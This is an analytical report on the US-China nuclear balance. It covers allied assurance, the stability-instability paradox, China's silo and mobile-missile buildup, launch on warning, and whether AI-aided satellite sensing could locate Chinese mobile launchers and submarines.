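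Japan and South Korea rely on extended deterrence, an American promise to defend them that may include using nuclear weapons. They worry that a president might not risk losing Los Angeles to protect Tokyo or Seoul. Damage limitation makes the promise more believable by reducing the damage the United States would suffer if it kept it. Defense Priorities, an American think tank that favours military restraint, says protecting allies is one reason the United States leans towards counterforce. A secure second strike would be enough for a country that wanted only to deter attacks on itself.

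South Korea is the more worrying case because many of its citizens want the country to have its own nuclear weapons, including 71 per cent of respondents in a 2022 poll by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs. In 2023 Washington set up a joint group with Seoul to consult on nuclear planning, and South Korea reaffirmed its commitment not to build nuclear weapons. But North Korea's arsenal is the main reason for the public's interest, so it is hard to predict how much an American statement about China would add to it.

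Allies can also see China's missile force for themselves, and it gives them reason to doubt that Washington would accept the destruction of American cities for their sake, whether or not an American official mentions vulnerability. In *Nuclear Weapons and the Future of American Power*, Acton and Panda (2026) expect the credibility of American commitments to allies to erode in any case. An explicit statement accepting vulnerability could speed up this erosion by suggesting that Washington was resigned to it, so the timing of the statement and prior consultation with allies would matter. American troops stationed in Japan and South Korea would still make it harder for Washington to abandon those allies after such a statement.

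### The stability-instability paradox

The claim that accepting vulnerability would embolden China depends on what scholars call the stability-instability paradox. In 1965 the American political scientist Glenn Snyder observed that a stable nuclear balance could make smaller wars more likely. If both sides are sure that neither will start a nuclear war, each can fight with conventional weapons without much fear of one. The paradox implies that if China had a secure second strike, it could expect the United States not to use nuclear weapons to stop an invasion of Taiwan, and would then have to worry only about American conventional forces.

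The paradox could embolden Washington as much as Beijing, because an American president who believes that China would use nuclear weapons only in retaliation would see less risk in intervening in a conventional war. It helps whichever side expects to win with conventional forces. The paradox also requires both sides to believe that they can keep the fighting conventional, and Glaser and Fetter think this is doubtful enough to deter a large attack. A war that involved strikes on the Chinese mainland, attacks on submarines and disrupted communications would be hard to control.

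India and Pakistan are the usual test of the paradox. In 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops crossed into Indian-held territory near Kargil, and India fought to expel them without crossing the line that divides Kashmir. In May 2025, a conflict lasting several days escalated quickly to Indian air strikes deep inside Pakistan, which Perry World House calls a rare instance of conventional conflict between nuclear powers. Both conflicts fit the paradox because the two countries fought without using nuclear weapons. But they had also fought three wars before 1998, so nuclear weapons can't fully explain why they fight. Pakistan also openly threatens to use nuclear weapons first, rather than assuring its opponent that a conventional war will stay conventional.

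China's history doesn't fit the stability-instability paradox well. The 1969 border clashes with the Soviet Union began in March, when Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on Zhenbao Island. Mao took that risk even though China lacked a secure second strike. Chinese pressure on Taiwan seems to fit the paradox better, since it has increased as China's ability to retaliate has improved, but China's navy, air force and conventional missiles improved over the same years and would explain the pressure just as well.

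Statistical tests of the paradox have produced conflicting results. Robert Rauchhaus found in 2009 that pairs of nuclear-armed states were far less likely than other pairs to go to war but more likely to have lesser military disputes, as the paradox predicts. Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller reexamined the question in 2015 with what they considered better methods and found no significant difference in wars or lesser disputes. There are only a few nuclear-armed pairs, and they have fought very few wars, so the results depend heavily on how researchers treat a handful of cases.

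The evidence therefore does not show that acknowledging vulnerability would embolden China. It reveals even less about the effect of a formal admission than about the effect of the underlying balance, because all these cases concern what countries could do to each other and none includes such an admission. If China's leaders already believe that they can retaliate, they would learn little about their own weapons from an American statement. They could infer something about American resolve, which is harder to observe, but an American government could try to offset any impression of weakness by strengthening its conventional forces in the region at the same time.

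### How each side reads the other

In *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, Zhao (2026) argues that gaps in perception shape the nuclear relationship more than deliberate strategy. Both governments want to avoid nuclear war, but each sees the other's strategy as aggressive and its own as a response. According to Zhao, mainstream Chinese analysts judge a country's strategy by whether it uses nuclear weapons to deal with non-nuclear threats and whether it hopes to win a nuclear war. They believe the United States does both and China does neither. In its reviews, the United States reserves the option of using nuclear weapons first, and these analysts see official support for damage limitation as preparation for winning. Academic arguments about whether the United States could disarm China have added to their suspicion, even though the scholars were not speaking for the government.

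American officials reject this description. According to Zhao, they hold that Washington would use nuclear weapons first only in extreme circumstances, and that its main nuclear aim towards China is to deter Chinese first use. They regard damage limitation as a sensible goal for a country with the means to pursue it. American strategists also tend to assume that China, like any other nuclear power, would use nuclear threats to gain whatever it could. They expect that China, despite its no-first-use pledge, would threaten to escalate if it were losing a conventional war, in order to make the United States back down. In *China and America Are Courting Nuclear Catastrophe* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), Zhao likewise writes that each side fears the other will use nuclear weapons first.

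Misreadings of this kind also occur when people from both countries deal with each other directly. Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, recalls a closed-door crisis simulation he helped organise, in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint while the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. One exercise cannot show how often this would happen in a real crisis, but the participants had less at stake than real leaders would and more reason to be patient.

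Zhao sees little prospect of arms control agreements soon and puts more hope in each government examining how its own policies look to the other side. This would help where fear comes from a mistake, such as treating an academic article as official policy. It would help much less with damage limitation, because the Chinese analysts have largely understood it correctly. The United States wants to reduce the harm that Chinese retaliation could do, and explaining its motives better would not make China's surviving missiles any safer.

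## China's nuclear buildup and the future of the asymmetry

In 2019 China had about 290 nuclear warheads, most of them on missiles that could not reach the continental United States. It now has about 620, according to *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang 2026), and has built some 320 new missile silos. Asymmetric strategic stability requires that China be able to retaliate, and a larger force makes retaliation harder for the United States to prevent. The buildup also reduces the inequality that gives the idea its name, and many American officials doubt that China will stop at a secure second-strike capability.

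### The force in 2026

*Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) calls the new silos and mobile-missile bases the largest expansion of China's arsenal ever. The figures below, from its table *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026*, show which weapons the warheads are meant for, but China keeps most of the warheads in storage.

| Weapons | Launchers | Warheads | Main protection against a first strike |
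|---|---|---|---|
| DF-31B missiles in new silos | 320 | 150 | Number of silos, quick launch |
| DF-5 missiles in silos | 23 | 71 | Reinforced silos |
| DF-31A, DF-31AG and DF-41 missiles on trucks | 132 | 188 | Movement and concealment |
| JL-3 missiles on six submarines | 72 | 72 | Concealment at sea |
| DF-26 regional missiles on trucks | 300 | 100 | Movement and concealment |
| H-6N bombers | 20 | 20 | Tunnels beside the airfield |
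| Warheads for launchers not yet in service | | 19 | |

China began building three silo fields in its northern deserts in March 2020. Yumen has 120 silos, Hami has 110 and Yulin has 90. These silos are for solid-fuelled missiles, which crews can launch much faster than the old liquid-fuelled ones. China is also adding 30 silos for the liquid-fuelled DF-5 in mountains further south and east, which will bring the number of DF-5 silos to 48.

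Nobody outside China knows for certain how many of the desert silos hold missiles. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025) says China has probably loaded more than 100. Kristensen and colleagues searched images from several commercial satellite companies and saw no widespread loading, though it could have happened between images. They can reproduce the Pentagon's count of more than 600 warheads only by assigning up to 160 to these silos. The estimate of 620 warheads therefore depends partly on silos whose contents they could not check.

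Some of the silos may not have worked at first. American intelligence reported in early 2024 that corruption had left China with silo lids that could prevent an effective launch. That spring, Kristensen and colleagues saw covers over more than 30 silos at Yumen, and they think the covers hid repairs.

### What 320 silos cost an attacker

To be confident of destroying a silo, an attacker would typically aim two warheads at it in case one fails. China's silos are about three kilometres apart, so one warhead is unlikely to destroy two of them. Attacking all 320 would therefore take 640 warheads, or 36 per cent of the 1,770 that the United States has deployed. That is nearly half of the roughly 1,350 on American missiles, which are the warheads fast enough for a surprise attack. The remaining 700 or so missile warheads would have to cover the rest of China's forces and deter Russia.

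Unless the attacker knows which silos are empty, it has to use all 640 warheads. If only 100 silos held missiles and American intelligence could identify them, 200 warheads would be enough. The United States once planned to use this kind of uncertainty to protect its own missiles. In 1979 President Carter approved a scheme to shuttle 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters, but Ronald Reagan cancelled it two years later. The Pentagon estimates that China has 550 launchers for intercontinental missiles but only 400 missiles. China may have no such plan, however, and missile production may simply be lagging behind silo construction.

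Putting one warhead on each missile also helps. An attacker that uses two warheads on a DF-31B silo destroys at most one Chinese warhead. A DF-5B can carry up to five, so its silo is a much more tempting target.

Absorbing American warheads does not guarantee that China could retaliate. If each attacking warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target, as in the earlier invented example, about 13 of the 320 silos survive. If fewer than half of the silos hold armed missiles, about six of those missiles survive. The 44 American interceptors, fired four at each missile, could engage eleven. If China waits out an attack, its silos may therefore do little to overcome missile defences. If it fired all 150 warheads before the attack landed, they would far outnumber those the interceptors could engage. Much of the silos' value against interceptors therefore depends on China launching early,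 or on American leaders fearing that it would.

The silos' location also protects them. They lie deeper inside China than nearly all its other known intercontinental missile bases, beyond the range of American conventional cruise missiles. An attacker would have to send bombers through Chinese air defences or use nuclear weapons, breaking the taboo against their use and leaving no doubt about who had used them first.

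### Trucks and submarines

China intends to use nuclear weapons only in retaliation, and its 132 mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles suit that purpose better than its silos do. An attacker has to find the launchers before it can destroy them, and extra warheads don't help with the search. The DF-31AG's eight-axle launcher handles rough ground better than its predecessor's, which gives crews more places to hide. The DF-41 can carry up to three warheads, so even a few surviving launchers could do great damage.

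Kristensen and colleagues say that no adversary could prevent China from retaliating with at least some of its missiles, because China can disperse launchers in tunnels across vast mountainous areas. Wu was less confident, calling China's ability to retaliate far from assured as of 2010. China's force has grown a great deal since then, but Kristensen and colleagues base their claim on judgement rather than a model of a nuclear exchange, and Wu's worry about collapsed tunnel entrances still applies.

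Submarines are the weaker part of the force. China has six Type 094 boats with twelve missiles each. The Pentagon says they have kept up "near-continuous" patrols since 2021, but satellite images from 8 March 2026 show all six in port, four at their base on Hainan island and two at a shipyard. An attack that day could have destroyed the whole fleet without having to find any boats at sea. Even the JL-3 missile cannot reach the continental United States from the South China Sea, where the submarines are based, so they would first have to move north, probably to the Bohai Sea. A quieter class, the Type 096, is behind schedule.

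On 6 July 2026 a Chinese submarine fired a missile with a dummy warhead into the Pacific. Xinhua's *Chinese navy conducts test launch of strategic missile by submarine* (2026) did not name the missile. In *PLA Navy conducts test launch of strategic missile by submarine* (Guo and Liang, 2026), the military commentator Zhang Junshe thought it was the type China had paraded in 2025, with a range of more than 8,000 kilometres. Kristensen and colleagues believe it was the older JL-2, flying to its full range of about 7,200 kilometres for the first time. If they are right, the test showed that a crew could carry out a long-range launch, but with a missile that China no longer deploys.

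### Launch on warning

The Pentagon says China is working towards what the PLA calls an "early warning counterstrike" (预警反击), which is close to launch on warning. China probably had five early-warning satellites by early 2025. They can reportedly detect the launch of an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. Large ground-based radars then search for the incoming warheads. If both the satellites and the radars detect an attack, leaders can order the launch of the silo missiles.

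A missile from the American Midwest takes roughly half an hour to reach north-western China. The first alert could come more than 25 minutes before impact, but radar confirmation comes later. If radars detect a warhead 5,000 kilometres away, travelling at seven kilometres a second, leaders have about twelve minutes to confer, decide and get an order to the crews. They would have less time if the missile came from a submarine in the western Pacific.

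The PLA has practised parts of this. In December 2024 it launched several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre. In a November 2021 exercise, umpires told a launch battalion that an enemy missile would destroy it in five minutes, and its commander ordered it to launch immediately instead of evacuating. The report of that exercise did not say whether the battalion's role was nuclear or conventional.

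But China cannot launch on warning unless its missiles already carry warheads, and it may have only about 34 warheads in place. Analysts have described six alert stages, from everyday readiness to a launch order from the Central Military Commission, the body through which Xi Jinping commands the armed forces. To launch on warning, China would have to complete most of them before an attack began. Xi has also purged the missile force's leaders since 2023, which gives him a reason not to hand its officers warheads in peacetime. China may therefore want the equipment for launch on warning but plan to use it only in a crisis.

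Launch on warning makes a first strike less attractive, because the attacker may hit empty silos. The United States and Russia defend their own launch-on-warning systems as stabilising for this reason. But launch on warning also risks a launch in response to a false alarm. In November 1979 a training scenario appeared on American warning computers as a massive Soviet attack, and in June 1980 a faulty chip produced another false warning. In September 1983 Soviet satellites registered reflected sunlight as five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported the warning as a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles.

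Requiring two kinds of sensor to agree greatly reduces the risk of acting on a false alarm if the sensors fail independently. If satellites and radars each gave one false alarm a year at random, and leaders acted only when both reported an attack within ten minutes of each other, false alarms would meet that condition about once in 26,000 years. But the American failures of 1979 and 1980 occurred in the computers that handled the warnings, where a fault can make several sensors appear to agree. Officers caught both errors by checking with the sensors directly.

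China's silo fields may make small false alarms easier to recognise. A disarming attack on 320 silos would need hundreds of warheads, so Chinese leaders could dismiss a report of five missiles, as Petrov did. This would be harder if they feared a few missiles were aimed at them personally, or if the false alarm looked like a full-scale attack, as one did in 1979. They would also be more likely to believe any alarm during a war over Taiwan. Advance notice of missile tests removes one source of confusion. China notified Washington before a September 2024 test into the Pacific, but according to the U.S. Department of Defense, China has shown no interest in a regular arrangement like the one it has with Russia.

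### No first use and the 2025 white paper

Launch on warning is hard to reconcile with a pledge to use nuclear weapons only after a nuclear attack. The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook by the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, argued that China could comply with no first use and still fire once it had confirmed that enemy nuclear missiles were on their way. On this view, the enemy's launch counts as the first use. But satellites and radars don't show whether a missile's warhead is nuclear. China could mistake a conventional attack or a false alarm for a nuclear attack, and by launching in response it would use nuclear weapons first.

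Conventional attacks on China's nuclear forces remain the hardest case for its no-first-use pledge. Cunningham and Fravel found in 2015 that China was allowing limited ambiguity about how it would respond, mainly to deter such attacks. According to Kristensen and colleagues, Chinese officials have said privately that China reserves the right to respond with nuclear weapons. In 2021 Sha Zukang, a retired disarmament ambassador, went further and argued publicly that an unconditional pledge no longer suited China's relations with the United States unless Washington made a similar pledge or stopped undermining China's deterrent.

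The government has not followed Sha's advice. In a white paper on arms control in November 2025, it repeated that China would not use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances" and said that China keeps its nuclear forces "at the minimum level required for national security". It has still not defined that minimum, so it could say this with 300 warheads or 1,500. According to The Wire China's *Why China's Nuclear Ambitions Are Worrying the World*, China has also promised never to enter a nuclear arms race, which it defines by spending on nuclear weapons, or their quantity or scale.

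Chinese specialists have been more specific about numbers, but they seem to have had little influence. In May 2020 Hu Xijin, then editor of the nationalist newspaper *Global Times*, called for 1,000 warheads, and many arms control specialists disagreed with him. Construction of the silo fields had started two months earlier. Zhao (2024) reports in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* that shortly before foreign researchers discovered the fields, senior Chinese experts, including military ones, were still arguing that the existing deterrent was largely credible, which implied that it needed only modest improvements.

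### The projection of 1,000 warheads

The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. It first gave that date in 2021 and repeated the projection in December 2025, while noting that slower production had kept the stockpile in the low 600s through 2024. In 2022 it projected about 1,500 by 2035, but its last three reports omit that figure. Kristensen and colleagues think the Pentagon extended the growth of 2019 to 2023 in a straight line.

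China would have to add an average of 76 warheads a year from the start of 2026 to reach 1,000 warheads by the end of 2030. Kristensen and Korda estimate that it added about 20 in 2025. At that rate, it would have about 720 at the end of 2030. Production could speed up again once more silos are ready for missiles.

American forecasts of China's nuclear stockpile have been both too high and too low. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994, and in 1999 it projected more than 460 by 2020. In 2020 the Pentagon estimated that the stockpile was in the low 200s and expected it to double within a decade. By the Pentagon's later estimates, it doubled in about three years.

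China probably has enough plutonium and enriched uranium for about 1,000 warheads, and would need to make more to go far beyond that. By some estimates, two fast-breeder reactors under construction could yield 330 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium a year, enough for about 80 warheads at the 4 kilograms each that Wu assumed. China says the reactors are civilian, and the first was still undergoing tests in early 2025. *U.S. Enters Unprecedented Three-Way Nuclear Rivalry With China and Russia* (Chin and Mandhana, 2026) reports that some American researchers expect a new enrichment plant in Sichuan to make uranium for weapons, which China has not done for four decades. Zhang thinks nuclear material limits the buildup less than many analysts assume.

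### A new adversary, or a new ambition

Zhang attributes the buildup to a change of adversary. China's 1965 missile plan matched each missile to particular targets, from the Soviet Far East to the continental United States. After the border clashes of 1969, the Soviet Union became the main threat. Once China's force could hit Soviet cities in retaliation, in the 1980s, Chinese leaders judged it sufficient and stopped building. The force could do very little against the United States, but the United States was then almost an ally. After 2011, Chinese leaders began to regard the United States as their chief opponent. During Xi's military reforms of 2015 and 2016, they decided how large a new force should be.

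If Zhang is right, China will concentrate on weapons that can survive an American attack and reach the United States, and it will slow its buildup once its leaders trust their ability to retaliate. The first prediction fits the evidence well. About 410 of the 620 warheads are for land-based intercontinental missiles, and most of the new launchers are silos and trucks for such missiles. The second prediction can't be tested yet, though the halt in the 1980s is a precedent.

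Zhao doubts that military threats alone can explain the buildup. American weapons improved gradually, but China started three silo fields at almost the same time. China had not expanded its force much after Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative in 1983 or after the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002. Decoys or missiles that approach from unexpected directions would also counter missile defence better than silos do. If American weapons were the reason, Beijing could have said so and put pressure on Washington, but state media claimed the silos were windmills.

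Zhang's account can explain some of this. The same interceptor is more alarming when an adversary has it than when a near-ally does, which would explain why China stayed calm in 1983. It explains 2002 less well, since relations with Washington had already soured by then. Silos make more sense as a response to missile defence if China plans to launch the missiles in them on warning. The surprise among Chinese experts is harder to explain, because the specialists who followed American weapons most closely had not concluded that China needed such a large buildup.

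Zhao's own explanation is that Xi wants nuclear weapons to change how the United States treats China. Earlier leaders valued the bomb for status. Deng Xiaoping said in 1988 that without it China would not have been called an influential major power. Xi likewise called nuclear weapons a "strategic pillar" of China's great-power status in 2016, but Zhao thinks he also expects a larger arsenal to persuade a "strong enemy" to accept China's political system and coexist with it. Xi also removed earlier leaders' restraints on the military and consulted civilian experts less.

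Zhao's explanation predicts a fast buildup with some waste and no obvious stopping point. The speed fits, and so do the faulty silo lids, since China used to introduce new weapons in small steps that left time for testing. The secrecy fits badly, because a government that wanted to impress Washington with its arsenal had little reason to call its silos windmills, although it may have expected American satellites to find them anyway. China's large parade of nuclear missiles in September 2025 is better evidence for the explanation.

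The two explanations differ mainly on what would end the buildup. Both say that Xi's government sees the United States as a serious threat. Zhang argues that the arsenal's final size depends heavily on which missile defences and counterforce weapons Washington builds. Zhao argues that American restraint in those areas would not be enough to end the buildup if Beijing still believed that Washington wanted to weaken Communist Party rule.

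### Entangled forces and the charge of coercion

*The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma* (2023), by Henrik Stålhane Hiim, Taylor Fravel and Magnus Langset Trøan, traces the buildup to the interaction between conventional and nuclear forces. A security dilemma arises when one country's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe. As China's conventional forces grew stronger, Chinese strategists began to expect the United States to rely more on nuclear weapons in a war over Taiwan, perhaps by using a few first. They also worried that American conventional weapons and missile defences could weaken China's ability to retaliate.

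On this account, China should protect its nuclear weapons from conventional attack and prepare to answer a limited nuclear strike. The silo fields are out of reach of conventional cruise missiles, which fits the first goal. The DF-26, a regional missile, fits the second. China had 18 DF-26 launchers in 2018 and now has about 300, although Kristensen and colleagues assume that only a third have a nuclear role. The Pentagon says China is probably also seeking warheads with yields below 10 kilotons, for limited counterstrikes on military targets.

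American officials see the same weapons as tools of coercion. The Pentagon believes that Beijing increasingly wants its nuclear forces to limit outside involvement in a conventional war, as well as to deter a nuclear attack. That would take accurate regional missiles, small warheads and high readiness, all of which China has or may be developing. But a country that feared limited American nuclear use would want the same weapons and readiness. Evidence about Chinese threats or war plans would distinguish between the two explanations better than a list of weapons.

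New warhead designs would be more telling, because China would probably need test explosions to develop them. In February 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a small nuclear test on 22 June 2020, which China denied. International monitors recorded two small seismic events near China's test site that day but could not determine the cause. Zhang says the buildup uses designs that China completed before it stopped testing in 1996.

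The claim that China is racing for parity has the least support. At 76 new warheads a year, China would need about 40 years to match the present American stockpile of 3,700. Officials who warn of parity are sometimes comparing more than stockpiles. In 2021 Thomas Bussiere, then deputy head of US Strategic Command, said that he also looked at the readiness and posture of fielded forces. China already has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than the United States or Russia, and it could eventually load some with several warheads each. This is a reason to watch warhead production closely, but the recent slowdown does not fit a race for parity. Schneider and the officials he quotes put more weight on where China's production could lead than on its present total.

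The threat to China's second-strike capability best explains which weapons it has built, and the political motives Zhao describes help explain why it built so many so quickly. Neither explanation rules out coercion, because a government that acquires a secure second strike for defensive reasons may later discover that it can take greater risks in a conventional war.

### Whether the balance would still be asymmetric

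The United States had about thirteen times as many stockpiled warheads as China in 2019 and has about six times as many now. If the American stockpile stays the same, the ratio would fall to 3.7 to one at 1,000 Chinese warheads and 2.5 to one at 1,500. The numbers would still be asymmetric, but China would no longer be the "medium" nuclear power that Chinese writers call it.

The gap in the damage each side could do to the other would shrink faster than the gap in warhead numbers. If 800 of 1,000 Chinese warheads could reach the United States, 10 per cent of those survived a first strike and no defences stopped them, 80 would arrive. If each had the 425-kiloton yield that Kristensen and colleagues attribute to most of China's newer missiles, it would destroy a bit more than half the area that a one-megaton warhead would, so the 80 would match about 45 one-megaton warheads. Glaser and Fetter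 cite estimates that 40 one-megaton warheads could kill a fifth of the American population. Under the same assumptions, today's 410 or so warheads on China's land-based intercontinental missiles would match about 23.

At 1,000 warheads, China could come close to the assured destruction capability that many Chinese writers said it did not need. Goldstein (2022), in *Raising the minimum*, sees the buildup as a significant recalibration of minimum deterrence and a step towards confirming MAD. A larger arsenal would also weaken the Chinese argument that the stronger side owes the weaker one special restraint. China could ask for that restraint while its second strike was in doubt, but Washington would have less reason to grant it to a country it could not disarm, and more reason to ask China to accept limits of its own.

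There are faint signs that China might discuss limits. Before the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, Trump told Fox News that the Chinese had said they would stop building if he cut 2,000 American weapons. That cut would leave the United States with about 1,700 warheads in its stockpile to China's 620, a ratio of 2.7 to one. Trump's paraphrase is weak evidence of a Chinese offer. But the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) also notes that Xi's statement at the summit did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it joins arms control.

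Russia makes such a bargain harder for Washington. Against China alone, the United States could cut its stockpile by more than half and remain well ahead. But Russia has about 4,400 warheads, and a Chinese force of 1,000 would bring the two countries' combined total to 5,400, well above the American 3,700. An attack on China's silos would also take 640 warheads that the United States could then not use to deter Russia. American planners who want to be able to fight both countries at once could conclude that they need more weapons. China would then face a larger American arsenal, even if Washington had built part of it because of Russia.

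## AI and the search for mobile missiles and submarines

China's ability to retaliate depends heavily on hiding its roughly 132 mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles and whatever missile submarines it has at sea. AI could undermine mutual vulnerability if it let American planners locate these weapons. In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (Bracken 2026), Paul Bracken, an emeritus professor at Yale, argues that AI combined with drones, hacked phones, computer vision and sensors in space has made it possible to track mobile targets reliably, which nobody could do until quite recently. Physicists and engineers who have modelled the search are more sceptical, mainly because many of the obstacles have little to do with how well a computer analyses images.

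### From detection to a strike

To destroy a hidden missile, an attacker has to detect an object that might be a launcher, identify it as one, track it continuously, and strike before it moves out of reach. If each step works 95 per cent of the time, the attacker destroys only about 81 per cent of the launchers.

AI contributes most clearly to detection. Satellites and other sensors collect far more data than human analysts can examine in time. *AI and ISR*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the task as searching a vast amount of material for a target that may have moved by the time it is found. Software can check every image as it arrives and pass on the few that deserve a closer look.

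A military could identify mobile missile launchers with neural networks, programs that learn from labelled examples to tell a launcher from, say, a fuel tanker. It could also combine a vehicle's appearance with other clues, such as radio traffic. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2016) points out that a launcher's guards and separate warhead crews add to this traffic. An attacker might also follow the vehicles through hacked security cameras or automatic number-plate readers.

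Once an attacker has identified a launcher, AI could help track it by matching sightings from different sensors and predicting where it will reappear. Bracken compares this to a car insurer that gives drivers a discount for installing a phone app, then learns their habits in enough detail to tell whether a parent or a teenager is driving. But those drivers agreed to share their data, whereas a missile crew can leave its phones behind, and the Chinese government controls the networks and most of the cameras along the route. An attacker might still find one convoy through a guard's forbidden phone, but it would need a similar lapse, or some other clue, for every launcher.

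AI could also shorten the time between a sighting and the order to fire. However, improving one step has a limited effect if the others stay the same. Suppose detection, tracking and striking each work 90 per cent of the time and identification 70 per cent. About 65 of 132 launchers would survive. Perfect identification would reduce that to about 36.

### What it takes to find every launcher

Suppose, using invented figures, that American forces locate each launcher with a probability of 0.9 and destroy each one they locate with a probability of 0.95. The probability that they destroy each launcher is then 0.855, and on average 19 of the 132 survive. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) lists 124 launchers, of which 18 would survive on average. The table shows what happens as the combined probability rises, assuming that China has loaded all 188 warheads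 it has for these launchers and that the launchers survive or fail independently.

| Chance of locating and destroying each launcher | Launchers surviving, on average | Warheads surviving, on average | Chance that no launcher survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85.5% | 19 | 27 | about one in a billion |
| 95% | 7 | 9 | 0.1% |
| 99% | 1.3 | 2 | 27% |
| 99.92% | 0.1 | 0.2 | 90% |

For a 90 per cent chance of leaving no launchers, the attacker has to succeed against each one more than 99.9 per cent of the time. It could not test a system to that standard without fighting the war. The outcomes for different launchers are not really independent, since a flaw in China's camouflage or in American software could affect many at once. At lower success rates, complete success is therefore more likely than the table suggests.

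An attacker trying to limit damage could benefit from a lower standard. At 95 per cent, about nine warheads on mobile missiles would survive. The United States has 44 interceptors, enough to fire four at each of those warheads, though China's silos and submarines would add more. Even so, better tracking could encourage the United States to rely on missile defence well before it could find every mobile launcher.

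### A thousand wrong trucks

Launchers are rare among the vehicles that resemble them, so even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose it examines 100,000 truck-sized objects, including China's 132 launchers, and detects 99 per cent of the launchers but wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else. It would flag about 131 launchers and 999 other objects. Firing two warheads at each flagged object would take about 2,260, more than the 1,770 the United States has deployed.

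If the attacker had a second, independent detector of the same quality and counted only vehicles that both flagged, it would have about ten false alarms instead of 999, but it would miss three launchers on average instead of one. This is the best argument for combining many kinds of data, which AI does well. But it works only if the detectors make different mistakes. A tarpaulin-covered tanker with the size and shape of a launcher could fool both a camera and a radar.

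China could also cause such mistakes on purpose. Building 500 decoys good enough to pass both tests would add 500 targets to the list, however rarely the software mistook ordinary trucks for launchers. China could instead disguise real launchers as ordinary trucks. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, describe a 1980s Soviet programme to build a missile launcher that looked like a common articulated truck and weighed about as much as a loaded one. It would have been indistinguishable, even in the sharpest satellite images, from the hundreds of thousands of real trucks on Soviet roads.

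Fetter and Sankaran also doubt that an attacker could trust its software in a war. Neural networks learn from examples, and China has no reason to display all its wartime camouflage and decoys in peacetime. Engineers can partly make up for this with artificial images of launchers under different kinds of cover. But they would have to guess what China had prepared, and they would not have the months of fighting that a conventional war might give them to learn from their errors.

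### Searching from orbit

Ordinary satellite cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies. Over land, they have both about 30 per cent of the time on average. Fetter and Sankaran checked hourly weather records for two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, and found that satellite cameras could have observed all four at once for less than 1 per cent of the year.

Frequent passes matter as much as sharp pictures. The American company Planet has 21 satellites that can photograph a given place about six times a day, showing details half a metre across, and plans to raise this to as many as 30. A truck averaging 40 kilometres an hour could travel 160 kilometres from one pass to the next if there were six evenly spaced passes a day, and 32 kilometres if there were 30. Even an AI system that recognised the truck perfectly in every picture would have to find it again on each pass.

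Radar works at night and through cloud, so any serious attempt to track launchers from space would rely on it. During the search for Iraq's Scud missiles in 1991, the United States had one radar satellite, which passed over only every couple of days, according to a specialist quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1991). In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office examined a system of 21 large radar satellites. Fetter and Sankaran report that it would have cost $33 billion to $46 billion to design and build, and about as much again to operate for 20 years. The system could have imaged a given area at one-metre resolution only 20 to 40 per cent of the time. Raising this to 75 per cent would have taken 88 satellites, with each extra one costing about $1 billion.

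Radar satellites have since become much cheaper. ICEYE, a Finnish company, builds 85-kilogram ones for $5 million to $10 million each. They cover ground about a hundred times more slowly than the radars in the 2007 study, so matching those 21 satellites would take around 2,100 small ones. Building them at ICEYE's prices would cost $10 billion to $21 billion. SpaceX already operates thousands of communication satellites, so a constellation of that size is no longer implausible. But this comparison overstates what the small satellites could do, because their short antennas are worse at separating a slow truck's echo from that of the ground around it.

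Political scientists and engineers have drawn different conclusions from such trends. Lieber and Press (2017) argue that the computer revolution is making nuclear forces everywhere far more vulnerable. In their view, hardened silos already offer little protection against accurate missiles, and better sensors are now making forces harder to hide. They illustrated the danger to mobile missiles with North Korea, which is much smaller than China and has far fewer roads to watch.

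In *Hide and Seek*, a doctoral thesis in nuclear engineering at MIT, MacDonald (2021) tested how well radar satellites could track missile trucks. MacDonald simulated different arrangements of satellites, modelled how an attacker's uncertainty about a truck's position would grow, and worked out how the attacker would cover the possible positions with warheads. MacDonald found that a useful system would need at least 50 satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars, and that China or Russia could defeat it with measures that are cheap or already available. MacDonald therefore thought such systems were unlikely to upset strategic stability, now or in the future.

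Cheap satellites could make MacDonald's cost estimate obsolete, but the countermeasures would remain. In a later talk, summarised in CISAC's *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (2023), MacDonald said that other scholars had implicitly assumed that countries would operate their mobile missiles badly. Simple changes in how crews move and hide the missiles could keep them survivable. This depends on China's crews making those changes reliably, which outsiders cannot easily check.

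### Li Bin's radar and the trees

Chinese physicists studied the threat early. *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (Li Bin, 2007) analysed one American plan for 21 radar satellites, which Li assumed would be in service between 2015 and 2020. Li assumed the Chinese launcher would travel at only 20 kilometres an hour, because Doppler radar has more trouble detecting a slower truck.

The radar would need a clear view of the road. Li calculated that a satellite would have less than a one-in-four chance of detecting a launcher that kept close to the wall on a street beside three-storey buildings, and almost no chance on a road lined with trees on both sides. AI cannot recognise a launcher if the radar echo from it never reaches the satellite. Radar with a longer wavelength can pass through leaves, but it needs a bigger antenna to produce an equally sharp picture.

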